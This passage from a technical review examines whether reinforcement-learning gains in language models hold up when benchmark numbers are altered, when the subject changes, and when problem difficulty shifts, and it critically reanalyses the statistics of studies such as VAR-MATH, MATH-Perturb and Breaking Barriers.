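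| SRPO-Qwen-32B | 86.7 / 73.9 / 51.5 | 55.6 / 46.9 / 29.2 | 26.5 / 25.2 / 14.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 100.0 / 99.2 / 96.4 | 86.8 / 82.3 / 73.7 | 81.5 / 75.2 / 61.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 100.0 / 98.6 / 93.6 | 84.1 / 80.1 / 69.5 | 82.6 / 75.7 / 61.6 |
| SEED-THINK-v1.6 | 100.0 / 99.8 / 98.8 | 87.5 / 82.7 / 73.4 | 81.7 / 75.3 / 58.8 |
| OpenAI o4-mini-high | 100.0 / 98.2 / 93.4 | 91.8 / 89.0 / 78.1 | 93.4 / 87.0 / 76.7 |

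According to the abstract of *VAR-MATH*, the scores of "RL-trained models" fall by an average of 47.9% on AMC23. The falls are larger on the two AIME tests, at 58.8% for the 2024 problems and 72.9% for the 2025 ones. These figures average the strict declines of all six 7B models in the table, but one of the six, Qwen2.5-MATH-7B, is untuned. It had the largest decline of the six on AMC23 (94.5%) and AIME25 (100%).

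Another of the six, Light-R1-7B-DS, had no reinforcement learning from its developers, who trained it by SFT alone and used GRPO only on a larger 14B model (Wen, Cai and colleagues, 2025, *Light-R1*). Leaving out Light-R1-7B-DS and the model discussed before it gives average declines of 40.6%, 60.3% and 72.4%. The four remaining models still did much worse on the strict measure, but so did the two that should not have been in the averages.

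### Did reinforcement learning cause the losses?

If reinforcement learning had made models depend on particular numbers, trained models should lose more accuracy than untuned ones when the numbers change. On AMC23, the untuned Qwen2.5-MATH-7B fell from 36.9% to a loose score of 22.7%, while Skywork-OR1-Math-7B fell only from 73.9% to 72.0%. Yao and colleagues attribute the untuned model's fall to memorised test problems and Skywork's smaller fall to a better grasp of the underlying structure. This explanation fits poorly with their main conclusion.

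However, Skywork's reinforcement learning started from a model that DeepSeek had already trained on long worked solutions, not from the untuned model (*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues, 2025). *VAR-MATH* doesn't include that DeepSeek model, which would be the right baseline. Light-R1-7B-DS, which started from the same model and received only further supervised fine-tuning, was about as stable as Skywork. Skywork's stability may therefore come from the worked solutions rather than from reinforcement learning.

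In *VAR-MATH*, Yao and colleagues also cut off the 7B models' answers at 8,192 tokens. Models of this DeepSeek family average more than 10,000 tokens per answer on AIME24, according to He and colleagues. The same group reports a score of 69.8% on that test for Skywork, compared with 41.5% in *VAR-MATH*. For Light-R1-7B-DS, Wen and colleagues report 59.1%, compared with 40.8%. The token limit probably explains much of the difference. It affects original and altered problems alike, but it lowers the strict score especially, because a problem gets no credit if even one of its five answers is unfinished.

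The 32B models provide a better test. They had a limit of 32,768 tokens, and DAPO-Qwen-32B and SRPO-Qwen-32B are both versions of Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning, so we can subtract the untuned score from each. These are the gains in percentage points, using the loose score for the altered problems:

| Benchmark | DAPO, original | DAPO, altered | SRPO, original | SRPO, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
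| AMC23 | 58.9 | 58.3 | 53.3 | 46.5 |
| AIME24 | 42.9 | 43.0 | 46.8 | 39.0 |
| AIME25 | 33.8 | 29.4 | 23.0 | 22.4 |

DAPO's gains on AMC23 and AIME24 barely changed. The largest reduction in the table is SRPO's on AIME24, at 7.8 points, or between two and three problems out of 30. Any unaltered problems left in the AIME tests would make the gains look slightly more durable than they are. On the strict measure, DAPO's gain on AMC23 was 66.7 points, which is larger than its gain on the original problems.

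Some of these gains may come from formatting, as Lyu found for multiple-choice tests. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026), the untuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B often failed to finish with an answer in a box, and reinforcement learning corrected this. The gains from training tended to be larger on problems where missing boxed answers had been more common, though the correlation was modest (0.26). The untuned models in *VAR-MATH* may have had the same trouble, which would help to explain their very low strict scores. A model that solved every problem but left out the box a fifth of the time would complete a set of five only 33% of the time. Learning to box answers helps equally whatever the numbers are, so a gain that survives a change of numbers doesn't prove that the model learned mathematics.

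The best evidence for Yao and colleagues' view is Oat-Zero-7B, which they list as a version of Qwen2.5-MATH-7B trained with reinforcement learning. On AIME24, it gained 23.2 points over that model on the original problems and 14.4 on the altered ones. But on the other two benchmarks, the gain was slightly larger on the altered problems, at 31.7 points compared with 28.7 on AMC23, and 5.2 compared with 4.4 on AIME25.

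Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) therefore separately counts the problems where changing the numbers turned a right answer wrong and those where it turned a wrong answer right. *VAR-MATH* doesn't report these counts, so we can't tell whether DAPO's steady gains come from the same problems.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model more sensitive to the wording of a prompt. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) tests models that read images as well as text, and varies the wording of the prompt instead of the numbers. Changing the wording barely lowered the untuned Qwen2.5-VL's average score over seven benchmarks. The same change lowered the score by 2.9 points after GRPO with a single prompt format, and by 1.1 points after training with several formats.

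### Are the altered problems equally hard?

New numbers can make a problem harder because, as *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) points out, they also change its mathematical constraints. One *VAR-MATH* problem is to find the sum 2³ − 1³ + 4³ − 3³ + … + 18³ − 17³. Its template lets the sum end anywhere from the original 18³ − 17³ to 38³ − 37³, so a variant is never shorter than the original and is usually longer. On AIME25, the four large models each lost 6.3 to 6.9 points by the loose score. Such similar losses in models from four different developers could mean that some of the altered problems are harder, or that some of the reference answers are wrong.

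The same issue has complicated an older and better-known test. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made templates from 100 GSM8K problems and generated 50 variants of each. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the variants, and they suggested that language models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models using a statistical method that does not treat the 50 variants of each problem as independent. Only eight models showed a significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported, and after accounting for this, four of the eight changes were no longer significant. When the models wrote short programs and left the calculation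 to a computer, larger numbers no longer had a significant effect. This suggests that some of the original drop came from poor arithmetic rather than a failure to understand the problems.

*GSM-Symbolic* also added irrelevant clauses to problems, which lowered scores much more than changing the numbers did. In *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), however, newer models lost at most two points when the added clauses were clearly irrelevant. None of this work compares models before and after reinforcement learning.

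### When the old method stops working

A model could also memorise a method. It would then pass any test that changes only the numbers, but fail when a small edit makes the method inapplicable. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests these two kinds of change separately. PhD students with mathematical training took 279 of the hardest MATH problems and wrote two edited versions of each. The simple version can still be solved with the original method. The hard version looks just as close to the original but requires a different, harder method. Both edits always change the answer, which avoids the problem of the frog template.

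In one example, three of ten people at a round table are chosen at random, and the original question asks for the probability that they sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people speak in a set order, and the first and third speakers must each sit next to the second. The second speaker must therefore sit between the other two, which happens in a third of the cases where the three sit consecutively, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced this to the original question and answered 1/12.

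OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94.3% on the original problems, 95.0% after simple edits and 78.5% after hard ones. For DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, the model from *DeepSeekMath*, the scores were 37.3%, 33.3% and 13.6%. The hard versions are meant to be harder, so we would expect lower scores even from a model that had memorised nothing. Huang and colleagues therefore read 20 wrong answers and estimated that misapplied memories of the original problem or its method caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. These estimates are very rough because the sample was so small.

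Huang and colleagues also used problems from both the training and test parts of MATH, so their results can be used to check whether models had fitted the training part. Simple edits lowered DeepSeekMath-7B-RL's score from 42.7% to 35.4% on the 164 problems from the training part, but its score on the 115 from the test part rose slightly, from 29.6% to 30.4%. We would expect this if the model had partly memorised its training problems. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows the same pattern, falling from 45.1% to 35.4% on the training part and rising slightly on the test part. Huang and colleagues didn't test the untuned version of either model, so any memorisation could have happened at any stage of training.

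## Do the gains carry over to other subjects?

Applying what was learned from mathematics to programming, science or law is a larger step than solving the same kind of problem with new numbers. In the studies so far, training on mathematics has usually improved models' code and sometimes their answers to science questions. Results in medicine, law and finance are mixed. Several of the largest reported gains and losses depend on how the researchers scored or averaged the tests.

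### Gains shrink with distance from the training problems

For their distribution test, Chen and colleagues measured how similar problems were without using subject labels. They used an embedding, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and then grouped 44,785 problems into three clusters with similar lists. They trained a model on the 2,000 problems closest to the centre of one cluster and ranked the other 42,785 by distance from the centre of this training set. They then cut the ranking into five equal bins and drew 80 test problems from each.

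These are the gains over the untuned model, in percentage points:

| Model | Closest bin | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

The evidence is weak for Chen and colleagues' conclusion that excelling on a fixed distribution "can be actively harmful to robustness". The losses of 2.5 and 3.75 points are only two and three problems in a bin of 80. With so few problems, the standard error of a gain can be about 5.6 points, so both losses could easily be chance.

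The downward trend has better support, because the gains fall at every step. If distance made no difference, the five gains would have a 1 in 120 chance of coming out in this order. The 3B model shows the same order, but this isn't fully independent evidence because both models answered the same problems.

It is harder to tell what distance represents. Chen and colleagues describe the 44,785 problems as mathematics in one place, but elsewhere say they come from their four benchmarks, which include medical questions from HeadQA. If the farthest bin is full of medical questions, the test measures a change of subject. The distant problems might also be harder, but we can't check this because the paper gives the gains in each bin without the scores. A useful control would be a second model trained on 2,000 problems drawn at random from the whole collection. If its gains also shrank from the first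 bin to the last, distance from the training set would not be the main cause.

### Eighteen published models

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, compared 18 published models with their untuned versions on 16 benchmarks. Four cover mathematics and seven cover code. The other five, which Hu and colleagues call knowledge-intensive, cover medicine (two), law, finance and checking statements against tables. On average, reinforcement learning raised scores by 2.87 points in the subjects a model had trained on and lowered them by 3.19 points in the others.

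The changes varied widely around these averages, from −26.0 to +30.1 points in-domain and from −27.9 to +24.3 out-of-domain. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in-domain, and twelve got worse out-of-domain. The median changes were smaller than the averages, at +1.7 points in-domain and −2.5 out-of-domain.

Some of the extreme values probably have little to do with reasoning. In TabFact, the model decides whether a table supports a statement, so guessing would score about 50%. The untuned Qwen2.5-Coder-14B scored 4.3%, presumably because it failed to give answers that the scoring program could read. After reinforcement learning, it scored 64.7%.

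The averages also give more weight to benchmarks with more problems, and most of that weight goes to LegalBench, the law benchmark. Fino1-8B, a model trained on financial questions, lost 27.9 points on average in other subjects. It lost 32.4 points on LegalBench and less than 20 on every other benchmark, so LegalBench must have at least 64% of the weight in that average.

This affects one of the paper's main examples, a 7B model trained on code that lost 23.3 points out-of-domain. Hu and colleagues use it as evidence that the gains do not transfer. Yet the model improved on all four mathematics benchmarks, including a rise on GSM8K from 11.4% to 80.1%. Its average is negative mainly because of a real failure on one benchmark, LegalBench, where its score fell from 61.7% to 17.5%.

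### Three models trained on different subjects

The 18 models also differ in their training algorithms and settings, so Hu and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of a 1.5B model that DeepSeek had already taught to reason by SFT. Each copy practised on 40,000 problems in mathematics, code or knowledge-intensive subjects, with the same GRPO settings. These are the changes on some of the benchmarks, in percentage points:

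| Benchmark | Untuned score | Trained on mathematics | Trained on code | Trained on knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2% | +2.9 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| GSM8K | 74.7% | +4.2 | −4.7 | +1.0 |
| HumanEval (code) | 65.2% | +3.7 | −12.2 | −6.1 |
| MBPP (code) | 47.4% | +4.0 | +6.6 | +1.9 |
| BigCodeBench (code) | 11.2% | −0.3 | +14.1 | −1.2 |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 61.6% | +2.0 | +4.6 | +2.0 |
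| MedQA (medicine) | 26.1% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −4.0 |
| LegalBench (law) | 58.6% | −0.1 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| TabFact (tables) | 66.8% | +1.0 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0% | −7.3 | −4.8 | −10.6 |

Mathematics training helped with code more consistently than code training helped with mathematics. Knowledge training improved performance in mathematics but lowered the average score on knowledge benchmarks. The reward rose by 71% during knowledge training, so the model did learn to answer the training questions. "Knowledge" may be too broad a category, since a question bank covering many subjects does not necessarily prepare a model for financial analysis.

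Hu and colleagues checked these results with a pooled significance test, which compares the trained and untuned models within each benchmark and then combines the comparisons to estimate the overall change in the odds of a right answer. For the mathematics model, the odds rose by 19% on mathematics benchmarks and fell by 7% on the others, and neither change is likely to be due to chance.

The mathematics model's scores outside mathematics fell by an average of 1.81 points. This drop is significant but small, and most of it came from FinBench. Scores rose on eight of the twelve non-mathematics benchmarks, and if each benchmark counted equally, the average would be a gain of about 0.5 points. This is reasonable evidence that mathematics training does not reliably help with knowledge-intensive subjects, but weak evidence that it generally harms them.

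Repeating the mathematics experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gave a different pattern. Scores outside mathematics rose by 1.41 points, a significant gain. MedQA rose from 20.1% to 53.5%, while MBPP fell from 56.1% to 39.5%. Mathematics problems are unlikely to have taught the model much medicine, so I think a change in how it states its answers is a more plausible explanation for the MedQA gain than transfer to medical reasoning.

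Hu and colleagues count this run as further evidence of weak generalisation because the gain in mathematics, 6.47 points, was much larger. The result supports the claim that gains shrink outside the training subject, but it also shows that they don't always vanish.

They also tested the effect of longer training by saving the mathematics model every 100 steps:

| Training steps | Change in mathematics | Change elsewhere | Gap |
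|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +1.74 | −0.31 | 2.06 |
| 600 (about one pass through the data) | +4.53 | −0.92 | 5.45 |
| 1,200 | +4.72 | −1.47 | 6.19 |

The gap tripled, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. But more than 70% of the widening came from further improvement in mathematics, and the loss elsewhere stayed small. The measurements are also inconsistent. After one pass through the same kind of data, the model in this series scored 72.6% on MATH-500, while the main mathematics model scored 87.1%. There must have been some unexplained difference in training or scoring, so the trend within the series is more trustworthy than the comparison with the untuned model.

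To explain the pattern of transfer, Hu and colleagues had one language model solve problems from each benchmark and another label the steps, for example as planning or checking. The mix of steps was most similar between mathematics and code (a divergence of 0.18) and least similar between code and knowledge (0.69). The similarity between mathematics and code fits the transfer from one to the other. But the divergence between two subjects is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why training on knowledge helped with mathematics when training on mathematics did not reliably help with knowledge. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also found limited gains outside mathematics, though reinforcement learning preserved other skills better than SFT did.

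### Changing the questions and the reward separately

Studies of transfer often change the training questions and the kind of reward at the same time. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied them separately. The questions came from competition mathematics, a multi-subject web collection or ordinary chat requests, only 4.4% of which concerned mathematics or statistics. The reward came from either a verifier with access to the right answer or a reward model, a network trained on human preferences that scores the whole response without a reference answer. The main runs all started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a model without instruction training, and used 5,000 prompts and the same algorithm.

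These are some of the scores, in per cent. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, and AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's conversational replies over GPT-4 Turbo's.

| Training questions | Reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA-Diamond | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | none | 71.6 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 29.9 |
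| Web | verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 38.9 | 35.1 |
| Mathematics | reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 49.0 | 34.3 |
| Web | reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 45.5 | 47.8 |
| Chat | reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 61.2 |

The choice of questions and reward affected conversation scores much more than mathematics scores. Training on chat requests raised the MATH-500 score almost as much as training on mathematics with known answers. On AlpacaEval 2, which tests conversation, training on chat requests with a reward model raised the score to 61.2%, while training with a verifier never raised it above 35.1%. A second judge gave lower scores but the same ranking.

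If training on chat requests works about as well as training on mathematics problems, it probably taught the model little new mathematics and mostly helped it use what it already knew. Better formatting explains little of the MATH-500 gain. Yin and colleagues classified the wrong answers and found that reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of all answers to about 20%, while correct reasoning in the wrong format made up only 1.8% before training.

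The large gains in code are harder to interpret because formatting faults can lower an untuned model's score. In tests of the untuned 8B version, many programs contained typed-out codes for line breaks instead of actual line breaks. Correcting this raised its MBPP score from 9.8% to 43.1% without any training. Yin and colleagues made the correction before comparing models, but other formatting faults may remain. Mathematics training raised the HumanEval score by only 1.8 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which already had instruction training, compared with 24.4 points for Qwen3-4B-Base.

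### One untuned model, three science scores

In Yin and colleagues' study, training on mathematics with a verifier did not change the GPQA-Diamond score. Two other studies, both using Qwen3-4B-Base, report GPQA gains of 9.0 points (Yang, Wang and colleagues, *When Domains Interact*, 2026) and 15.8 points (*To Mix or To Merge*, 2026).

Different starting scores explain part of the disagreement. Before any further training, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 43.4% on GPQA in Yin and colleagues' test, 20.1% in *To Mix or To Merge* and about 10% in Yang and colleagues' first measurement. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. Yang and colleagues' model was still below chance after mathematics training, at 19.6%, so its gain may have come from giving readable answers more often.

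The same problem affects their mathematics results. Before training, the model scored about 40% on MATH-500 in their measurements but 71.6% in Yin and colleagues'. That difference is larger than any of the gains they measured, which ranged from 18 to 26 points after training on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. The gains may therefore not show broad transfer.

The gain in *To Mix or To Merge* is more convincing. Before reinforcement learning, the model had been through SFT on 14 million examples covering mathematics, science, code and conversation, and it scored 42.7% on GPQA-Diamond. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the score to 58.5%, compared with 53.8% for reinforcement learning on science. The benchmark has 198 questions, so a gain of 15.8 points is far larger than the likely chance error. *To Mix or To Merge* suggests that these science questions depend more on logic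 and calculation than on knowledge of facts. If so, the result is compatible with the weak transfer to law and finance in Hu and colleagues' experiment. Mathematics training also improved the scores on both code benchmarks, by 3.7 and 2.6 points, but hardly changed the score for using software tools.

Logic puzzles show a clearer limit. Yang and colleagues used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Training on such puzzles raised the model's score on them from 21% to 98%, while training on mathematics raised it only to 30%. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model's original training text contained much more mathematics than logic, so that almost any reinforcement learning could bring out its mathematical ability.

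Zhu and colleagues found nearly the opposite for mathematics, where training on other subjects did little or seemed to lower the score. They trained models on mathematics, code, general knowledge or database queries and calculated guaranteed scores in the other three subjects. In nine of the twelve combinations, the guaranteed score was above the untuned model's score, which is strong evidence of some transfer. Mathematics was the most useful subject to train on. A low guaranteed score does not prove that training did harm, because the true score may be higher. Still, the contrast suggests that the broad gains in mathematics reported by Yang and colleagues depended on the low starting score.

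### Training on more kinds of problem

Most of these experiments trained a model on one subject. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) tested whether more variety helps. They built 400 environments, each a program that generates problems of one type and checks the answers. The types include sorting numbers, solving Sudoku puzzles and finding a function with a given derivative. When a model gets at least 90% of the hardest current problems right, the program starts generating harder ones.

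Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 random environments and took 50 problems from each, for a total of 2,500 test problems. They then trained four models on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the remaining environments, using the same training settings throughout. Each larger set included the smaller ones. For all four models, accuracy on the 50 unseen environments rose with the number of training environments. Since a single environment can generate unlimited problems, the variety of environments seems to matter more than the number of problems.

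Some of the unseen environments may have near-copies in the training set. For example, the collection includes the grid puzzle Binario both with and without a rule about adjacent cells. If a test environment has one near-copy, random selection would include it in the set of 256 training environments about 64% of the time, but in the set of 16 only 4% of the time. Training on more environments may therefore help partly because it covers more near-copies of the test environments. Keeping similar environments on the same side of the train-test split would separate this effect from broader transfer.

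The results on ordinary benchmarks are less open to this objection. Zeng and colleagues continued training a 1.5B model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of RLVR. Training on all 400 environments for about 1,100 GPU-hours raised its average on six benchmarks by 3.37 points, compared with 0.49 points from 3,600 more GPU-hours on its original data. The original data already covered mathematics, code, logic, science and following instructions, so the new environments added something that a broad collection of fixed problems had not. In a second comparison with identical training settings, training on the environments beat training on 103,000 mathematics problems by about two points. All six benchmarks test mathematics, code or logic, so they don't show whether the gains carry over to subjects such as law and medicine.

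Mixing subjects can also add variety to training. In *To Mix or To Merge*, a model trained on mathematics, code, science, instruction following and tool use together scored 81.2% on the 2024 AIME, while a model trained on mathematics alone scored 77.7%. But on GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model scored 53.6% and the mathematics model 58.5%. The mixed run lasted 1,000 steps and each single-subject run 400, so the AIME gain may partly come from longer training.

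The order of subjects matters if a model learns them one after another. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a model trained only on science scored 38.3% on GPQA. Further training on mathematics lowered its score to 25.4%, whereas training on mathematics first and science second gave 40.8%. Training on a mixture of mathematics, science and logic avoided the large loss. The model scored 40.0% in science and 95.4% in logic, compared with 38.3% and 88.1% from training on each subject alone, but lost about two points in mathematics.

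Mixing subjects does not always work so well. Hu and colleagues trained a model on about 13,300 problems from each of their three subjects. It scored 1.9 points higher than the untuned model in code, but 3.6 points lower in mathematics and 2.2 lower in knowledge. The mathematics result includes a MATH-500 score of 66.0%, which may be affected by the same measurement problem as their longer training series. In *Gym-V* (2026), which uses visual tasks, training on broad categories helped with other categories, but narrow training sometimes taught a default strategy that failed elsewhere.

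*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) tests whether subjects conflict during mixed training by comparing the directions in which they change the model. Mathematics and code tended to conflict with most other subjects and with each other. The paper suggests that Qwen3 models had already learned so much mathematics and code that further training mainly refined specialised skills. However, the conflicts were weak. On a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to +1 (the same direction), nearly all the values were within 0.15 of zero. This is compatible with the gains from mathematics training in other studies, because two subjects can change the model in slightly different directions at each step and still both improve by the end.

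## Does training at one level of difficulty help at another?

Reinforcement learning on easy problems usually helps a model with somewhat harder ones of the same type, but the gains shrink as the problems get harder. Some harder problems require a model to combine skills or find a new method. Models seem able to learn to combine skills when the training rewards it, but most evidence suggests that they don't learn to find new methods.

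### Hard for whom?

Researchers define difficulty in several ways, and a problem can be hard by one definition and easy by another. Some use human judgements, such as a question's school grade. Others have the model they are about to train attempt each problem several times, and count the problems it rarely solves as hard. Chen and colleagues instead had another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, use a written rubric to sort MATH problems into five levels, from direct use of a basic formula (level 1) to reasoning from first principles (level 5).

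Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates difficulty from the results of many test-takers. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, treated language models as the test-takers. They used the simplest version, which has one parameter for each question:

P(right answer) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(β − θ))

Here θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 1 and a 12% chance at difficulty 3. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit a record of which models solved which questions. Kordi and colleagues took these records from a public leaderboard with results from more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks.

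If every model answers every question, this formula ranks the questions in the same order as a count of how many models solved each. It also assumes this order is the same for every model, which can only be roughly true.

Kordi and colleagues compared their difficulty scores with measures they call human-based, using rank correlation (1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order). The strongest correlation was 0.56, with answer length on MATH. The number of reasoning steps correlated at 0.49 on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge test MMLU, questions with longer answers were slightly easier for models (−0.28). They conclude that models and people find different questions hard. However, answer length is a poor guide to what people find hard, so the low correlations may partly reflect poor measures.

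Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, used a better measure of human difficulty, the success rates of people who took the American Mathematics Competitions. They tried to predict each problem's difficulty from a model's internal activity as it processed the problem. For the best model, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with human difficulty. On GSM8K, where the difficulty scores came from other language models, the best correlation was 0.58. During GRPO training of a small model, the predictions of human difficulty improved as its test score rose, while those of model-based difficulty got worse. This suggests that human difficulty is relevant to models. But the two measures came from different sets of problems, and difficulty may be harder to predict among GSM8K's fairly uniform problems.

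### Training on a narrow band of difficulty

Kordi and colleagues divided each benchmark into ten equal bins, from easiest to hardest. They trained seven models on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. Training helped most in bins of similar difficulty. The gains shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and some scores fell below those of the untuned model. On BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, training on the hardest bins lowered scores on easy questions.

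They suggest that earlier studies, including one that used reinforcement learning, may have overestimated transfer between levels. But they trained only with SFT, which can lower scores for other reasons, as it did in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The bins were also small, with about 130 questions each for GSM8K. These results are therefore weak evidence of how well reinforcement learning transfers between levels.

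### Does training transfer down but not up?

Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train five copies of each model, each on a different difficulty level of MATH problems, and tested every copy on the training problems from all five levels. They concluded that training on hard problems transfers well to easier ones, while models trained on easy problems struggle with harder ones.

The untuned model scored 95.5% on level 1 and 52.0% on level 5. The 7B model trained on level 5 scored 94.5% on level 1, and the one trained on level 1 scored 52.0% on level 5. The paper cites the gap between the two trained models' scores as evidence, but that gap shows only that level 5 is harder.

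Subtracting the untuned scores gives a better test. These are the 7B model's gains in percentage points, with brackets where a model took the test on its own training problems:

| Trained on | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | (+1.5) | +2.5 | +1.5 | +2.0 | 0.0 |
| Level 2 | −1.5 | (+4.0) | +6.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Level 3 | 0.0 | +3.5 | (+7.0) | −1.5 | +4.5 |
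| Level 4 | −2.0 | +1.0 | +4.5 | (+6.0) | +5.0 |
| Level 5 | −1.0 | +3.5 | +1.5 | −1.0 | (+12.0) |
| *Untuned score* | *95.5%* | *87.5%* | *76.5%* | *74.0%* | *52.0%* |

Transfer to harder problems (the entries above the brackets) averages +2.4 points, compared with +0.85 for transfer to easier problems (the entries below). This is the opposite of what Chen and colleagues claim, although the untuned model's high scores on easy problems left little room for improvement there. For the 3B model, the averages are +0.85 for harder problems and +1.85 for easier ones. The scores move in steps of half a point, which implies about 200 problems per level and a standard error of up to 3.5 points for each entry. The results don't show a consistent difference between the two directions.

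The largest gain is the 12 points at level 5, which took the model's score to 64.0%. Since it had practised on those very problems, this isn't evidence of generalisation. Chen and colleagues also tested models on a separate set with equal numbers of new problems from each level, apparently 40. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Trained on | 7B, level 5 | 7B, all levels | 3B, level 5 | 3B, all levels |
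|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 50.0 | 79.0 | 22.5 | 69.0 |
| Level 1 | 50.0 | 79.0 | 32.5 | 72.0 |
| Level 2 | 47.5 | 78.0 | 35.0 | 72.5 |
| Level 3 | 50.0 | 79.0 | 45.0 | 77.0 |
| Level 4 | 55.0 | 81.0 | 47.5 | 78.5 |
| Level 5 | 52.5 | 81.5 | 47.5 | 78.5 |

(The overall scores for level 2 are averages of the five level scores. The published averages, 79.0% and 72.0%, don't match them.)

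The 7B model trained on level 5 solved 52.5% of new level-5 problems, one more problem than the untuned model. The model trained on level 4 did slightly better. Across all levels, the best 7B model solved only five more of the 200 problems than the untuned one.

The 3B results look much stronger. Training on level 5 raised the level-5 score from 22.5% to 47.5%, and models trained on harder problems did better overall. But even here, the claim that training on easy problems does not help with harder ones looks doubtful, since training on level 1 raised the level-5 score by 10 points and training on level 3 raised it by 22.5 points.

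The starting score of 22.5% also looks too low. On the larger set of level-5 training problems, the same untuned model scored 43.5%, and training on those problems raised its score by only 3 points. It would be strange for the training to help eight times as much on new problems as on the ones in the training set. More likely, the untuned model did unusually badly on these 40 problems.

The comparison is also biased in favour of the trained models, because Chen and colleagues saved several versions of each one during training and chose the version with the best overall score on these same 200 problems. They made no such selection for the untuned model.

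### Is it best to train on the hardest problems?

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, make a stronger case for hard training data. They had each model attempt every GSM8K training problem five times, then trained copies with GRPO on different tenths of the set, each with about 750 problems. These are the gains on the GSM8K test, in percentage points:

| Training problems | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | Phi-4 | Llama-3.1-8B |
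|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 10% | 3.5 | 8.3 | 14.9 | 36.5 |
| Middle 10% | 26.7 | 24.3 | 28.5 | 39.4 |
| Random 10% | 29.5 | 34.9 | 36.2 | 39.4 |
| Hardest 10% | 34.2 | 39.4 | 37.3 | 40.3 |

Training on the hardest problems gave the best results for every model. The advantage was largest over training on the easiest problems, at up to 31 points, but few developers would train only on those. The advantage over training on a random selection was 1 to 5 points.

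Pikus and colleagues attribute the pattern to the fact that GRPO learns only from groups with both right and wrong answers. They found that 3.7% of Qwen3-4B's groups were mixed in this way on the easiest problems, compared with 34.1% on the hardest. Llama-3.1-8B started with a much lower score, and 20.9% of its groups were mixed even on its easiest problems, which would explain why it learned nearly as much from them.

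The gains are suspiciously large, however. A gain of 39.4 points means the untuned Qwen3-14B scored at most 60.6%, whereas Chen and colleagues measured 88.4% for an older model half its size. Many of the 14B model's answers may have been in a format that the scoring program could not read. If so, the model could already solve some of the "hard" problems but answered them in the wrong format, and training on them would have taught it the right one.

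Pikus and colleagues also report that only training on the hardest problems improved performance on much harder competition mathematics. They tested this on 15 problems, half of the 2025 AIME, with eight attempts at each. The score rose from 33.3% to 40.0%, a difference of one problem.

Other studies reached different conclusions about which difficulty is best. Kordi and colleagues list two in which training on easy data worked as well as the alternatives, or nearly so. Part of the disagreement must come from the definitions, because a modern model can often solve even "the hardest 10%" of grade-school problems. Level 5 was also about the right difficulty for GRPO in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Based on the untuned 7B model's score, sampling five answers per problem would give both right and wrong answers for at most 94% of level-5 problems, compared with at most 21% at level 1.

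Very hard problems also give GRPO no training signal when every answer in a group is wrong. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of five answers contains a success only 5% of the time. Sampling 64 answers raises this to 47%, but no practical number of samples will help if the model has almost no chance of solving the problem. The best training problems for GRPO are therefore those that the model sometimes solves. These may be the hardest or the easiest in a collection, depending on the model.

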